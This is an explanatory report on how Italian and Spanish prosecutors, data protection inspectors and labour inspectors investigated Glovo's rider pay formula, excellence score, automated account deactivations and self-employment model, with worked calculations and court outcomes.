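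The dispute was about a new unit called "tempo effettivo calmierato", roughly "capped actual time". Glovo had previously paid for the time it estimated a delivery would take. It now counted the time the rider actually took, but only up to a limit. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that the algorithm used statistics to set a limit for each of the four segments of a delivery. If the limit for the ride to the customer was eight minutes and roadworks made the ride take fifteen, the other seven did not count towards the hourly minimum. The time between finishing one delivery and accepting the next did not count either.

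The consultants looked at about 26,000 riders in June 2026. They calculated that the formula had left out 343,000 of 1,197,000 hours, or nearly 3 in every 10, which is about 13 hours a month for each rider. More than half of the riders did not reach the promised €14, and the average was €13.76. Glovo said that the consultants were mistaken and that practically all riders reached €14.

Both sides could be dividing the same pay by different numbers of hours. Suppose a rider works ten hours, the formula counts seven, and the company pays €98, which is €14 per counted hour but €9.80 per hour worked. Glovo would call the pay compliant, and the prosecutors would disagree. Further testing of the software cannot settle the dispute, because it is about which hours the rule should count.

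At €14 each, the 343,000 uncounted hours come to €4.8 million for June alone. Yet if riders averaged €13.76 for every hour worked, their pay fell short of €14 by only 24 cents an hour on average, or less than €300,000 for the month. The difference is probably this large because €14 is a minimum and many deliveries pay more. High earners would also raise the average and hide other riders' losses. The claim that 3 hours in 10 went uncounted therefore does not mean that riders lost 30% of their pay.

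It is unclear which hours make up the 1,197,000. Il Post contrasts Glovo's unit with the whole time between login and logout, the measure the Milan court used for Deliveroo in 2023. The consultants' data came from Glovo through the competition authority, which passed them to the prosecutors on 6 August. Vinciguerra reports that when the authority asked for login hours, Glovo answered that the figure was "not available". Without it, nobody outside the company could calculate the total by the court's measure. If the 1,197,000 hours leave out some of the waiting between orders, the true gap is larger than 28%.

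The prosecutors could check the remedy only because another agency had already asked for data, and they had to rely on figures that Glovo itself had supplied. The data protection authority, which had already fined Foodinho over its use of riders' data, also had an interest in the same algorithm.

Storari called the method for setting pay "completely opaque". Decree-Law 62 of May 2026 requires platforms to give workers clear information about the algorithms that determine their pay, but he argued that riders could not tell whether the new formula left them better or worse off. AssoDelivery (2026), the platforms' trade association, lists other duties in the decree that could make hours easier to prove. Platforms must use strong authentication and keep the official payroll ledger, and riders may not hand their accounts to someone else. The rule on accounts matters to an auditor because login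 hours on a shared account do not show how long each person worked.

### Deliveroo's agreement and the September ruling

Ten days after opposing Glovo's plan, the same prosecutor had approved one from Deliveroo, according to Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026). The two plans have much in common:

| | Glovo | Deliveroo |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hourly rate | €14, up from €10 | €14, up from €10 |
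| Hours it applies to | Actual delivery time, up to limits set by the algorithm | "Estimated active time" |
| Minimum per delivery | €3 | €3.77 |
| Prosecutor's opinion | Against | In favour |

Deliveroo's fee includes three minutes of waiting at the restaurant. The company pays for longer waits at the €14 hourly rate, up to the average waiting time in the rider's city. If that average is eight minutes and a rider waits for twelve, Deliveroo pays for five extra minutes, or about €1.17. To check that payment, an inspector would need the record of the wait and the data behind the city average, both of which Deliveroo holds.

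The trade union USB complained that Deliveroo's model was the same as the Glovo model that the prosecutors had just rejected. But the two plans were at different stages. The consultants had a month of Glovo's data, whereas Deliveroo had yet to put its commitments into practice and hoped that the control would end once the authorities had verified them. Glovo says that it had also agreed its pay rise with the prosecutors, at a cost of about €12 million a year (about €300 for each of its 40,000 riders), and was surprised when they changed course. Deliveroo's plan could still be rejected too, once there are records to check it against.

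The prosecutors also asked the judge to make Foodinho explain its algorithm to workers and the state and hire riders as employees, at least those who worked close to full time. They pointed to 4,000 riders who each made 4,000 deliveries a year, or about 13 a day in a six-day week. The May decree contains a presumption of employment like the one in the Platform Work Directive. Storari argued that being able to refuse a delivery is not the same as being able to negotiate its price. He estimated that Foodinho had avoided €38 million in contributions over three years.

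Glovo maintained that its riders were self-employed and earned more than the logistics agreement would give them. It wanted to negotiate a dedicated collective agreement with the unions, and it threatened to leave Italy if it had to hire the riders.

On 21 September Crepaldi rejected the request to make Foodinho hire its riders. He held that the labour court should decide whether they are employees, according to Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l’istanza del pm* (2026). He kept the judicial control in place, so an administrator remains inside the company while it adjusts its pay system. The inspectors of 2021 had no such administrator to watch what happened after they delivered their reports.

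Under the ruling, the criminal judge can supervise the pay formula but will not decide the riders' status. A labour court can decide that, but it has no administrator at Foodinho. In a separate case, a Turin court has held that waiting for orders is working time and that Glovo must pay for it, which supports the prosecutors' position on hours. Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026) reports that Storari has appealed against the September ruling and still maintains that riders go unpaid for about 30% of their activity.

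## Inspection records: the Italian data protection authority inside Glovo's systems

The Milan prosecutors had to work from riders' phones and from figures that Glovo had given another agency. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already seen much more. Between December 2022 and July 2023, its inspectors spent six days at the offices of Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. They had employees open the company's systems in front of them and took copies of database records.

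### The first inspection and its appeal

The Garante had inspected Foodinho once before, in July 2019, when the company had about 19,000 riders. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It noted that the company had cooperated poorly. According to the Garante's English summary, *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, an "excellence system" ranked riders and determined who could book shifts first, and an algorithm called Jarvis assigned the orders. Foodinho had disclosed only part of how the ranking system and the algorithm worked.

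The most important charge concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets a company use software alone to make significant decisions about people if this is necessary for a contract with them. The company must then let them give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Foodinho had no such arrangements. The Garante ordered it to create them, to check regularly that its algorithms gave fair and accurate results, and to prevent customer ratings from discriminating against riders.

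The Garante also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million that summer. According to Brave New Europe, both companies were fined for not adequately disclosing how their algorithms assigned jobs and managed performance.

Foodinho appealed, and a Milan court annulled the order in April 2022. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the order became final. But it had no force during those 17 months, when all the later visits took place.

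### The message to a dead rider

Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo rider, died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, while making a delivery. Two days later his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken its terms and conditions. His family told the press. The Garante opened an investigation and sent in the privacy and technology fraud unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police.

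Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, reconstructs what happened partly from the company's internal chat. At 9:01 on 3 October an operations manager suggested to an employee that they do "as for the others" and set the account to "disabled". The system required a reason but did not list death, so the employee chose "other".

Foodinho called the message a human error, but the Garante disagreed. A person had closed the account, but the software sent the same text whenever any rider's status changed, whatever the reason. The text also implied that the closure was final, although riders could ask Foodinho to reopen their accounts. The message to Galassi had led the inspectors to a fault that affected every rider.

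### Six days on site

In December 2022 Foodinho's head of operations logged in while the inspectors watched. A live map showed the position of riders in any city where Glovo operated, along with their phone numbers. Because the whole group shared one platform, the Garante concluded that staff abroad had been able to see Italian riders too. The inspectors also found that the company still held the personal data of riders whose accounts it had closed as far back as 2016.

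In February 2023 a company analyst counted the accounts closed or suspended in 2022 and found 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks. There were more blocks than the 36,545 riders who had delivered at least one order that year, so some riders were probably blocked more than once.

The difference between blocks and deactivations matters under Article 22. The software imposed blocks automatically, for example when a rider held too much cash from customers, had an expired document or reached an earnings limit of €5,000. An employee lifted the block once the rider had dealt with the problem. A deactivation began with an email about suspected misuse, and the rider had six days to reply before the company closed the account.

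The July 2023 visit was more technical. It followed a report that the Garante had received on 7 July about the riders' app, and it included a live query of the company's database. The inspectors went through these steps:

1. They looked at the data passing between the app and the back end, the company's servers. Two values appeared for riders, the excellence score and another called "rating".
2. They asked what the rating was, and the company's representatives did not know.
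3. They had the database opened, found a table of ratings calculated from customer feedback, filtered it for riders working in Italy and exported the result.
4. The company then explained that the table, with values from 0 to 1, belonged to a business model it did not use in Italy. What the app received was left over from an older version. Since 2021 the back end had simply given every rider a 4.5.
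5. Using an operations employee's login, they viewed the server's response to a request for the value. It was 4.5.

That last step is a good example of checking a company's explanation, because it took one request and no source code. But a single response of 4.5 cannot show that every rider had the same value, or that no other part of the system used the ratings in the table. The minutes of the visit also record a statement that the excellence score used the rating as a variable, though the statement may mean the customer feedback that did count towards the score. The Garante accepted that the company did not use the separate rating in Italy.

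### How the excellence score worked

Foodinho's staff explained the excellence score during the second visit. It ran from 0 to 5 and covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform, leaving out days when the rider did not use it. It had four parts, also marked from 0 to 5, and their weights differed from city to city. These were the weights in Florence, where Galassi worked:

| Part | What it measured | Weight |
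|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Work in the six busiest hours of the week, usually weekend dinners | 17% |
| No-shows | Booked slots for which the rider never checked in | 5% |

Suppose a rider in Florence has 4 for deliveries, 3 for customer rating, 2 for high-demand slots and 5 for no-shows. The score is:

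0.45 × 4 + 0.33 × 3 + 0.17 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.38

The system then gave recent work more weight than older work, using a formula that the Garante did not publish.

The company's scoring gave more weight to working weekend dinners than to turning up for shifts. A rider who never worked weekend dinners could lose up to 0.85 points, while one who failed to turn up for shifts could lose at most 0.25. Foodinho argued that riders were free to choose their hours, but choosing not to work on Saturday night could lower a rider's score.

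The system also rescaled every part against the other riders in the city, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 5:

rescaled value = 5 × (rider's value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

In the company's example, the lowest customer rating in the city is 4 and the highest is 5. A rider rated 4.6 then scores 3 on that part of the total, and a rider rated 4.0 scores 0. If the lowest-rated riders leave and the lowest rating rises to 4.5, the rider with 4.6 drops from 3 to 1 on that part and from 3.38 to 2.72 in total, even though no customer has changed their rating. The system rescaled the total in the same way.

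This makes the score hard to audit from outside. Even with all of their own data from Foodinho, a rider could not recalculate the score, because it depends on the other riders in the city. To check it, an inspector needs the records for the whole fleet.

### Whether the score cost riders work

Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the Garante had to show that a low score significantly affected riders. Booking opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and riders with higher scores could book first. Foodinho said riders could choose freely among the slots, but its own table of bookings showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day, so riders who came later could not get them. The company had also written, in a notice explaining the score, that riders who failed to turn up harmed others who could have taken the slot.

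A rider called Marco, from the town of Rieti, told Daily Sabah that after more riders joined in 2021 he was "unable to book any hours", fell behind with his rent and looked for another job. Riders and unions there blamed bots that grabbed slots as soon as they became available, regardless of ranking. Foodinho closed accounts for using bots, which it detected partly by looking for slots on different days booked less than a second apart.

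The full slots show that the ranking could shut riders out, but the Garante did not calculate how much work low scorers lost. It could have compared scores with hours booked, since Foodinho held both. The evidence was enough for Article 22, but a claim for lost pay would need that calculation.

In November 2023 a Palermo court ruled that three parts of Glovo's rider score were discriminatory: deliveries, high-demand slots and no-shows. Together they made up 67% of the score in Florence. The Garante criticised the remaining part, customer ratings, because customers may judge riders by who they are, and added that delivery counts could disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health. These arguments are plausible given the formula's design, but the Garante did not test them by comparing the scores of different groups.

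### The hidden score and the trade union study

Before the July visit, researchers outside the company had already come across the rating. ETUI's *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems*, published in 2023 by the research institute of Europe's trade unions, describes how a team led by the algorithm analyst Claudio Agosti took apart the behaviour of Glovo's rider app. This is called reverse engineering. The researchers had no access to the company's servers, so they studied what the app did and what data it exchanged. They reported three problems, which can be set against the results of the inspection:

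| What the researchers reported | What the inspectors found | What the company answered |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden score that did not match the excellence score | A separate "rating" in the back end, with a value of 4.5 | Left over from an old version, the same for everyone and not used |
| The app tracked riders outside working hours | Tracking continued with the app in the background and, until 22 August 2023, with it closed | Google Maps, built into the app, collected the location, and a bug in 2021 may have caused continuous tracking |
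| The app sent personal data to third parties that its documents did not mention | Riders' data went to Google, Braze and mParticle | These were contracted suppliers, and the company stopped the errors once it knew of them |

The researchers were right that the hidden score existed. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported at the time that the company possibly based decisions on it, but the inspection found no evidence of that. The researchers could see the score arrive on a phone, but they could not find out where it came from or what else used it. The inspectors could, because they had the database and someone to question.

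However, the inspectors had missed the rating on their two earlier visits. The Garante found that Foodinho itself had learned of it only through the July inspection. While writing its answers, the company also discovered that old code might still be sending data to Google and that the app had been giving riders' precise location to Braze, a messaging service. It had installed these suppliers' ready-made software without fully knowing what the software collected.

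The report of 7 July 2023 very probably came from Agosti's team, but the decision does not name the sender. ETUI says that the researchers passed their new evidence to the Garante. The inspectors then went straight to the topics the study had covered, the rating and the data sent to third parties. EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* gives the researchers' own account, in which the investigation confirmed their technical discovery. The outside research helped to establish where to look, and the inspection produced evidence that the Garante could use in a sanction.

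### The company's expert report

Foodinho denied that software alone made any of these decisions. It submitted an expert report which concluded that employees were really involved in closing accounts. The inspectors had obtained the database query behind the report as well as its results, and the Garante found several flaws:

- **The query could not find automatic closures.** It selected only records that contained an employee's email address in a particular format. If the software had closed an account by itself, the query would have skipped it.
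- **The workload was too low.** The experts argued that staff had few enough cases to review them properly. They counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, or about 13 a day. The analyst's figure for the whole year works out at about 17 a day, and there were also nearly 150 blocks a day.
- **Averages hid the busy periods.** The experts found that staff checked new riders' documents at a speed a human could manage, on average. The detailed data included peaks well above the speed that the experts themselves considered humanly possible.
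- **Human changes to scores were rare.** The report found 198 manual changes in seven days across Italy. The Garante thought this far too few for thousands of riders, and noted that correcting a score is not the same as assigning one.

The first flaw is the same problem as a company choosing its own sample. It may have been an honest mistake, but someone reading only the report would probably have missed it. The Garante caught it because it had the query and staff who could read it.

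The results file also contradicted other statements by Foodinho. The company had said that it did not close accounts in Italy for "many reassignments" or "bad rating", but employees had recorded both as reasons. A reassignment is an order that a rider refuses or hands back, and Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders or cut their work for refusing orders. Outside call centre staff had also closed accounts, although Foodinho had said that they only registered new riders and helped them during deliveries. The Garante reminded the company that making false statements to it is an offence.

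On deactivations, though, the Garante's evidence was partly indirect, because it had no recording of an employee approving closures without reading them. It pointed to categories of deactivation that left an employee little to judge, such as two accounts in one rider's name working at the same time in different cities, and held that Foodinho had not shown that its manual checks were meaningful. Under the GDPR a company must be able to show that it complies, so the lack of proof counted against Foodinho. To prove that the reviews were a formality, the Garante would probably have needed logs of how long each one took.

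### Spain, double jeopardy and employment status

Foodinho also objected that the Garante had no power to decide the case, because Foodinho's Spanish parent, GlovoApp23, owned the platform and determined how it worked. When a company handles data across EU borders, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country of its main establishment, which here would have been Spain's AEPD.

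During the first investigation, the Garante found signs of cross-border processing and informed the AEPD. In November 2019 the AEPD agreed that the Italian authority was competent for Foodinho, whose processing affected only riders in Italy. According to IAPP's *Italian DPA fines food delivery app 2.6M euros for GDPR violations*, the two authorities also opened a joint investigation into the parent. In the second investigation, the Garante concluded that it did not need the cooperation procedure because Foodinho signed the riders' contracts, and both its privacy notice and its 2019 agreement with the parent named it as the company responsible for the riders' data. The Court of Cassation had used similar reasoning when it revived the first fine.

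That settled who could fine Foodinho, but the parent still controlled the software. The employee who closed Galassi's account said that the automatic email was the parent's responsibility. When the Garante asked how many people across the group could see riders' data in other countries, Foodinho refused to answer, saying the question went beyond the authority's powers. In January 2024 it promised to work with its parent to review the data going to third parties within six months, but its next submission included no update. A joint inspection in Barcelona with the AEPD might have got those answers.

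Foodinho's second procedural argument was double jeopardy, and it called the new investigation a "photocopy" of the first. The Garante replied that the new one covered a different period, a partly different group of riders, and new practices such as facial recognition. It added that otherwise a company that had once paid a fine could never be inspected again for similar conduct. Foodinho had weakened its case by submitting a table that listed many of the differences.

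The company also argued that Italy's restrictions on monitoring employees remotely did not apply because its riders were self-employed. The Garante declined to classify the riders and held that the restrictions protected them either way. Foodinho had therefore needed an agreement with the unions or a permit from the labour inspectorate before it could use the app to monitor them. Not having to settle the riders' status gives the Garante a considerable advantage over the labour inspectors and prosecutors in Milan, who have spent years in court over it.

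### The 2024 fine and orders

On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. It found violations in almost every area the decision covered, including privacy notices, security, automated decisions and storage periods. Foodinho's terms and conditions made riders responsible for customers' data, as if they were suppliers, and required them to keep a register of their data processing and help with impact assessments.

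The Garante also banned facial recognition, which Foodinho used to check that the person working owned the account. The company said this helped prevent the exploitation of workers through borrowed accounts. The Garante found that no Italian law authorised it, and that a rider could pass the check and then hand the phone to someone else. Foodinho had suspended the system for more than seven months because of faults that could wrongly block riders, so the service evidently worked without it. Privacy and labour enforcement can conflict here, since labour inspectors need to know who was really working.

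The Garante cited the 2021 order as an aggravating factor. Foodinho had made no significant changes after that order. Yet the fine was about €137 per active rider, almost exactly the same as in 2021. The two rider counts are not strictly comparable, but the repeat offence does not seem to have made the fine much heavier per rider.

The orders were more detailed than those of 2021. Foodinho had 30 days to delete the facial recognition data and 60 days to rewrite its messages and give riders access to a human reviewer free to ignore the software's output. It had to stop penalising riders for refusing orders, turn off GPS when the app was in the background, and show an icon whenever GPS was on. It also had to test its algorithms for accuracy and guard against discriminatory customer ratings, repeating that check each time it changed how feedback affected the score.

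The weak point is again the check on the remedy. Foodinho was to carry out the tests itself, starting within 60 days and finishing within another 90, but the Garante asked for a progress report after 90 days, two months before the tests had to be complete. The Garante already had reason to doubt Foodinho's promises, because in February 2024 the company had sent it new messages for riders with blocked accounts and by November still had not put them into use. Foodinho did make some changes during the investigation, removing the fixed 4.5 rating in January 2024 and restricting the live map by country in February.

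Foodinho had 30 days to appeal or to settle by paying half the fine. No court appears to have ruled on the 2024 decision.

### The missing shift records

The Garante objected in both investigations to how long Foodinho kept data. In 2019 the company kept riders' routes for ten months. By the second investigation it had kept them for more than four years, and explained that ten months had proved too short to meet tax obligations and answer requests from public authorities. For most other records it had set a limit of ten years after the contract ended, partly to defend itself in legal disputes. The Garante told it to set a separate period for each kind of data, based on what the data was for.

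In January 2026 the general manager of Glovo in Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted its data on riders' shifts, according to LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026). Four riders were suing Foodinho for recognition as employees and for unpaid wages from 2019 to 2025, and the judge had asked for records of shifts and the incentive system. The manager said the deletions began on 19 May 2025 on the instructions of the company's privacy officer. Foodinho argued that the data no longer existed because it had abolished the incentive system.

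The Garante had ordered Foodinho to erase only the facial recognition data. The GDPR also lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, which was one of the reasons Foodinho had given for its ten-year limit. But the Garante did not tell the company to preserve shift records for the labour courts, although its decision cited several of their rulings against Foodinho. Doing so would have taken the Garante little effort, and the labour judge might then have had the records.

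## Inspection records: Spain's labour inspectorate and Glovo

The Italian authorities could act only against Glovo's local subsidiary. The parent company is based in Barcelona, so it falls under Spain's Labour and Social Security Inspectorate, which has offices in each province. Since at least 2019 its inspectors have argued that Glovo's self-employed riders were employees. By September 2025 Glovo had accumulated penalties of more than €450 million in Spain, according to the law firm ECIJA's *The National Court forces Glovo to pay contributions for its "riders"* (2025). Glovo now employs its riders in Spain, but Spanish courts still disagree about whether it had to, partly because the company changed its app several times.

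### What the inspectors looked for

Spanish law treats people as employees if they work under someone else's direction and on that person's account, meaning the other party takes the profits and bears the risks. The signed contract does not decide whether someone is an employee, so an inspector has to compare it with how the work is done.

In June 2025 a judge ruled that Glovo had misclassified 3,572 couriers who worked for it between 2015 and 2018, according to Catalan News' *Judge rules over 3,500 Glovo couriers were misclassified as self-employed* (2025). The ruling, which followed from a 2019 inspection in Barcelona, was the largest judgment against Glovo's hiring practices up to that point. The judge relied on the fact that Glovo set the price of the service and the riders' pay, managed their schedules, bore the economic risk, and compensated customers for stolen items. A courier running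 their own business would normally set the price and pay for a lost parcel. Inspectors could find all these facts about Glovo in pay records, terms of service and the app's screens.

By then the Supreme Court had already ruled on the same model. In September 2020, in a case concerning a single rider, it held that Glovo's riders were employees, as The Star's *Spain's Supreme Court rules food delivery riders are employees, not freelancers* (2020) reported. The court reasoned that Glovo's app was the essential tool of the business and that the rider's phone and motorbike were minor by comparison. Glovo tracked riders by GPS and told them how to carry out deliveries. Based on its score, Glovo gave the best-rated riders first choice of time slots, so riders were less free to choose their hours than the contract suggested.

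The ruling treated a ranking algorithm as a form of supervision, and inspectors could look for the same features elsewhere. The legal scholar Fernández Docampo (2020) had similarly grouped the facts proved in earlier Glovo cases by how the app assigned work, paid riders, located them and scored them.

Provincial offices then brought their own cases. In 2022 the inspectorate in Gipuzkoa, in the Basque Country, issued notices totalling €410,587.71 against Glovo for failing to register 168 riders between October 2018 and December 2020. A social court, which hears employment disputes, found that the riders were employees (WageIndicator's *Social Court in Donostia-San Sebastián Recognizes Employment Relationship* (2025)). Because riders everywhere used the same app, each office could repeat the same reasoning, but bringing separate cases also meant that many courts could disagree.

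### The large fines and the appeals

In September 2022 the inspectorate fined Glovo €79 million in a case covering 10,614 workers, or about €7,400 per worker. A second fine followed, covering about 8,000 more workers. The labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, accused the company of obstructing the inspectors' work, while Glovo complained that the inspectorate had refused to accept its evidence.

Spanish inspectors can demand unpaid social security contributions and propose a fine for the same conduct. Glovo challenged such decisions in the administrative courts, which review the acts of public bodies, and at first it won. Pardo Gabaldón (2025), in *El modelo de contratación de los riders de plataformas digitales*, counts 20 first-instance rulings, all in Glovo's favour. In court, Glovo could present any evidence the inspectors had refused to examine. In one ruling, from July 2024, the court held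 that the evidence showed the riders were genuinely autonomous.

On 16 July 2025 the National High Court overturned one of these rulings and ordered Glovo to pay more than €15 million in contributions and interest. According to ECIJA, the court found that riders followed company instructions, used company resources and had no real autonomy in organising their work. But it cancelled the fine because there had been reasonable doubt about the riders' status until the Supreme Court's ruling.

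Employers owe contributions whether or not they were at fault, but a fine requires fault. The same reasoning could overturn other fines for work done before September 2020, even where the inspectors had classified the riders correctly.

Appeals also delay payment. The National High Court let Glovo put off paying notices worth just over €900,000, according to Crónica Económica. Glovo had cited losses of more than €209 million in 2023 and said that Spanish banks had reduced or withdrawn its credit. The judgment on the 2019 Barcelona inspection came about six years after the inspection, and by then Glovo had long since replaced the system the inspectors had examined.

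### Inspectors as witnesses

Six days before the National High Court's decision, a commercial court in Barcelona ruled for Glovo in a case brought by its rival Just Eat. Just Eat, which had hired more than 2,500 riders as employees, was claiming €295 million for unfair competition. The judge had to decide whether Glovo had broken labour law before ruling on the claim, so inspectors gave evidence.

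According to Pardo Gabaldón's account, the judge wrote that the inspectors who testified remembered the facts only in fragments. They admitted that they had not checked the inspectorate's claim that Glovo penalised riders for refusing orders. One had not read the judgments annulling her own reports, and one said that nobody could do the riders' job as a self-employed person. The judge concluded that the inspectors suffered from group bias and longed for "a completely administered world". Pardo Gabaldón thinks the judgment is legally correct but should not have included such remarks.

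The most serious of these criticisms is that the inspectors did not check whether the app penalised riders for refusing orders. Such a penalty is strong evidence of control, but riders' impressions of it are weak proof because they cannot see which orders the app offers to other people. Glovo's records of offers and refusals would have been much better evidence. Suppose that riders who have just accepted an order have a 50% chance of another offer within some fixed time, and that refusing one lowers the chance to 40%. About 385 acceptances and 385 refusals would probably be enough to detect the difference, provided that the inspector compared riders in the same area at the same time. A platform with thousands of riders almost certainly collects that many quickly. If the comparison showed no penalty, the inspectors could have dropped the allegation before a judge asked about it.

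Fading memories are a more ordinary problem, usually solved with screenshots and copied records. The judge may also have trusted the administrative rulings too soon, since the National High Court overturned one within a week.

### What the Rider Law changed

In May 2021 Spain passed a decree-law known as the Ley Rider, or Rider Law, which took effect that August. It presumes that couriers are employees if a company organises, directs or controls their work through an algorithm on a digital platform, though the company can still prove otherwise. Todolí Signes (2021), a labour law scholar, writes that the law reverses the burden of proof and lowers the threshold of dependence that makes someone an employee.

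The presumption of employment reduces what an inspector must prove about the software. The inspector has to show that an algorithm manages the deliveries, but if the evidence on other points is thin, the platform should lose. However, a company that removes visible controls from its app can challenge the presumption by denying that the algorithm controls the riders and by offering their new freedoms as proof of independence.

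Opponents argued before the Constitutional Court that no urgent decree was needed because the Supreme Court had already settled the debate (BOE 2023). The years of litigation that followed suggest that it had not. The presumption of employment did not settle it either, since the commercial judge in Barcelona stressed that the law allows proof to the contrary. The judge said that if even Glovo's newest model could not rebut the presumption, no platform could use self-employed riders.

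The Rider Law's other rule requires companies to tell workers' representatives, such as works councils, the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The rule gives inspectors no new right to that information, but they can ask for it under their general powers or act on a complaint that a company has withheld it.

*An incomplete double movement* (2025), an article in the *International Labour Review*, examines how this worked in practice at Just Eat and Uber Eats. It draws on 66 hours of observing couriers in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia between July 2022 and January 2024, and on 36 interviews, with 21 couriers, six dispatchers, seven trade union leaders and two inspectorate officials.

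The information rule had achieved almost nothing. At Uber Eats, no union had asked for the information. At Just Eat, a 2021 collective agreement went further than the law by providing for a joint commission to audit the algorithms, but by January 2024 nobody had set it up. The unions said faulty payslips and equipment were more urgent and that they lacked the technical knowledge to assess an algorithm.

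The inspectorate was no better prepared. The first official, interviewed in autumn 2022, had received no complaints, instructions or training on the rule and said, "we are simply not prepared". The second, interviewed about a year later, said that nothing had changed and that inspectors could not tell whether what a company gave them was worth anything.

The study's first interview took place in the same season as Glovo's €79 million fine. Inspectors could evidently bring a very large case about who organised the work while having no means of assessing the algorithm. However, the study did not cover Glovo, and the two officials interviewed cannot speak for the whole inspectorate.

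The study also shows why that assessment is still needed when couriers are employees. Uber Eats used subcontractors, known as fleets, to employ its couriers. Fleets gave couriers warnings, called strikes, if they fell short of targets such as two deliveries an hour, and several fleets had automated these warnings. But Uber Eats' algorithm assigned the orders, and the fleets' dispatchers said they did not know its criteria. An inspector who questioned the legal employer would have learned little about how orders were assigned. The Garante had a similar problem when Foodinho could not explain its parent's software.

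On 4 July 2025, after the study ended, the National High Court ruled on union rights and algorithmic transparency, according to Economist & Jurist's *La jurisprudencia española ahonda en la libertad sindical y la transparencia algorítmica*.

### How Glovo rebuilt its app

Glovo responded to the Rider Law by removing many of the features that had counted against it. *Bending the Algorithm*, a case study of that response, covers early 2020 to late 2024 and draws on 25 interviews with managers, programmers and outside experts, nine published interviews and more than 150 documents. The researcher got access through a personal connection with the general manager of Glovo in Spain, so its account of the company's reasoning is unusually detailed. Its evidence about riders comes mostly from the press.

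Glovo's management considered hiring the riders, as Just Eat did, or using subcontractors, as Uber Eats did. It decided to keep them self-employed and consulted several law firms about how to do so. It drew partly on a European court case about Yodel, a British parcel company, in which the court treated the freedom to refuse work, use substitutes, choose one's hours and work for competitors as signs of self-employment. According to the chief executive, Óscar Pierre, about 40% of the technical staff worked only on the changes for six months.

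The new app let riders log in whenever they liked instead of booking slots. Glovo abolished the excellence score, stopped penalising refusals and allowed riders to subcontract deliveries. It used their location only to match them with orders, although customers could still follow a delivery on the map. Riders could also choose a multiplier for their pay, initially from 0.70 to 1.30:

pay = (base rate + distance + waiting time + bonuses) × promotions × multiplier + tip

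A delivery worth €4 paid €2.80 at the lowest multiplier and €5.20 at the highest. At the same time, Glovo cut the base rate from €2.80 to €1.30, which gave more weight to distance and the other variable parts. One rider expected €2.92 for a 4.8-kilometre trip with a multiplier of 0.8. Assuming no promotions or tip, the price before the multiplier was €3.65, made up of the €1.30 base rate and €2.35 from the rest of Glovo's formula. The rider's only decision about the price was to take 20% off the amount Glovo had calculated.

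Another rider chose a multiplier of 1.3 and received two orders in ten hours, earning €7. After protests in August 2021, Glovo raised the minimum multiplier to 1.00.

An inspector could test how much freedom the multiplier gave riders by comparing the orders offered at each setting. If almost none went to riders at 1.3, the right to charge more would be of little use. But that would not settle the legal question, because any freelancer who charges more than competitors may lose customers. The inspector would also have to show that Glovo's software, rather than the customers, determined how many orders riders lost by charging more. Pardo Gabaldón, who otherwise agrees with the commercial court's ruling, doubts that the evidence proved riders could really set prices.

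Subcontracting created a different problem because login records could not show who had done the work and was owed the wages, as with shared accounts in Italy. A trade union official said that about five riders worked under each licensed account in Catalonia, and another said that some accounts were active for 18 to 20 hours a day. Glovo had also stopped checking that profile photos were accurate.

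Glovo divides its history in Spain into four models, which help to explain the conflicting judgments:

| Model and period | How riders got work | What judges have said |
|---|---|---|
| SLOT 1, 2015 to December 2018 | Time slots, with priority for high scores | Employees, according to the Supreme Court in 2020 and the Barcelona judge in 2025 |
| SLOT 2, January 2019 to August 2021 | Booked slots, with more freedom than before | Self-employed in 18 of the 20 administrative rulings |
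| FLEX, August 2021 until employment replaced it | Free login, multiplier, no score | Self-employed, according to the commercial court in 2025 |
| Employment, from January 2025 | Employment contracts | Not in dispute |

The commercial judge held that the Supreme Court's ruling covered only the first model. If that is right, inspectors had to gather new evidence after each redesign, although the company, the riders and the deliveries were largely the same. Pardo Gabaldón adds that no social court had yet examined the later models. The San Sebastián case seems to be an exception, since 24 of the 27 months it covered came after Glovo introduced SLOT 2.

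The redesign affected competitors too. At the end of 2022, Uber Eats partly returned to self-employed couriers because a major competitor was not complying with the Rider Law, according to *An incomplete double movement*. Several subcontractors left the sector and laid off their staff. Under the new system, Glovo also lost the control over supply that slots had given it, and service became less predictable.

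### The criminal case

A change to the criminal code in December 2022 made it possible to prosecute employers who use false self-employment. *La construcción social de la ventaja competitiva en el capitalismo de plataforma* (Meseguer Gancedo, Briales Canseco and Ramírez Melgarejo, 2025) reports that Pierre is accused of imposing illegal conditions through contracts other than employment contracts, and of keeping those conditions despite official orders and sanctions. The inspectors' correspondence with the company is therefore part of the evidence.

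After the courts had ruled against Glovo, the social security authorities told provincial inspectorates to check whether the company had recognised the riders concerned as employees and given them their rights. Glovo answered only that the original relationship no longer existed when the request arrived, according to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026). On Glovo's reasoning, a new model meant a new relationship, so there was nothing left to correct. Inspectors could not test that claim through letters alone and needed to look again at how riders worked.

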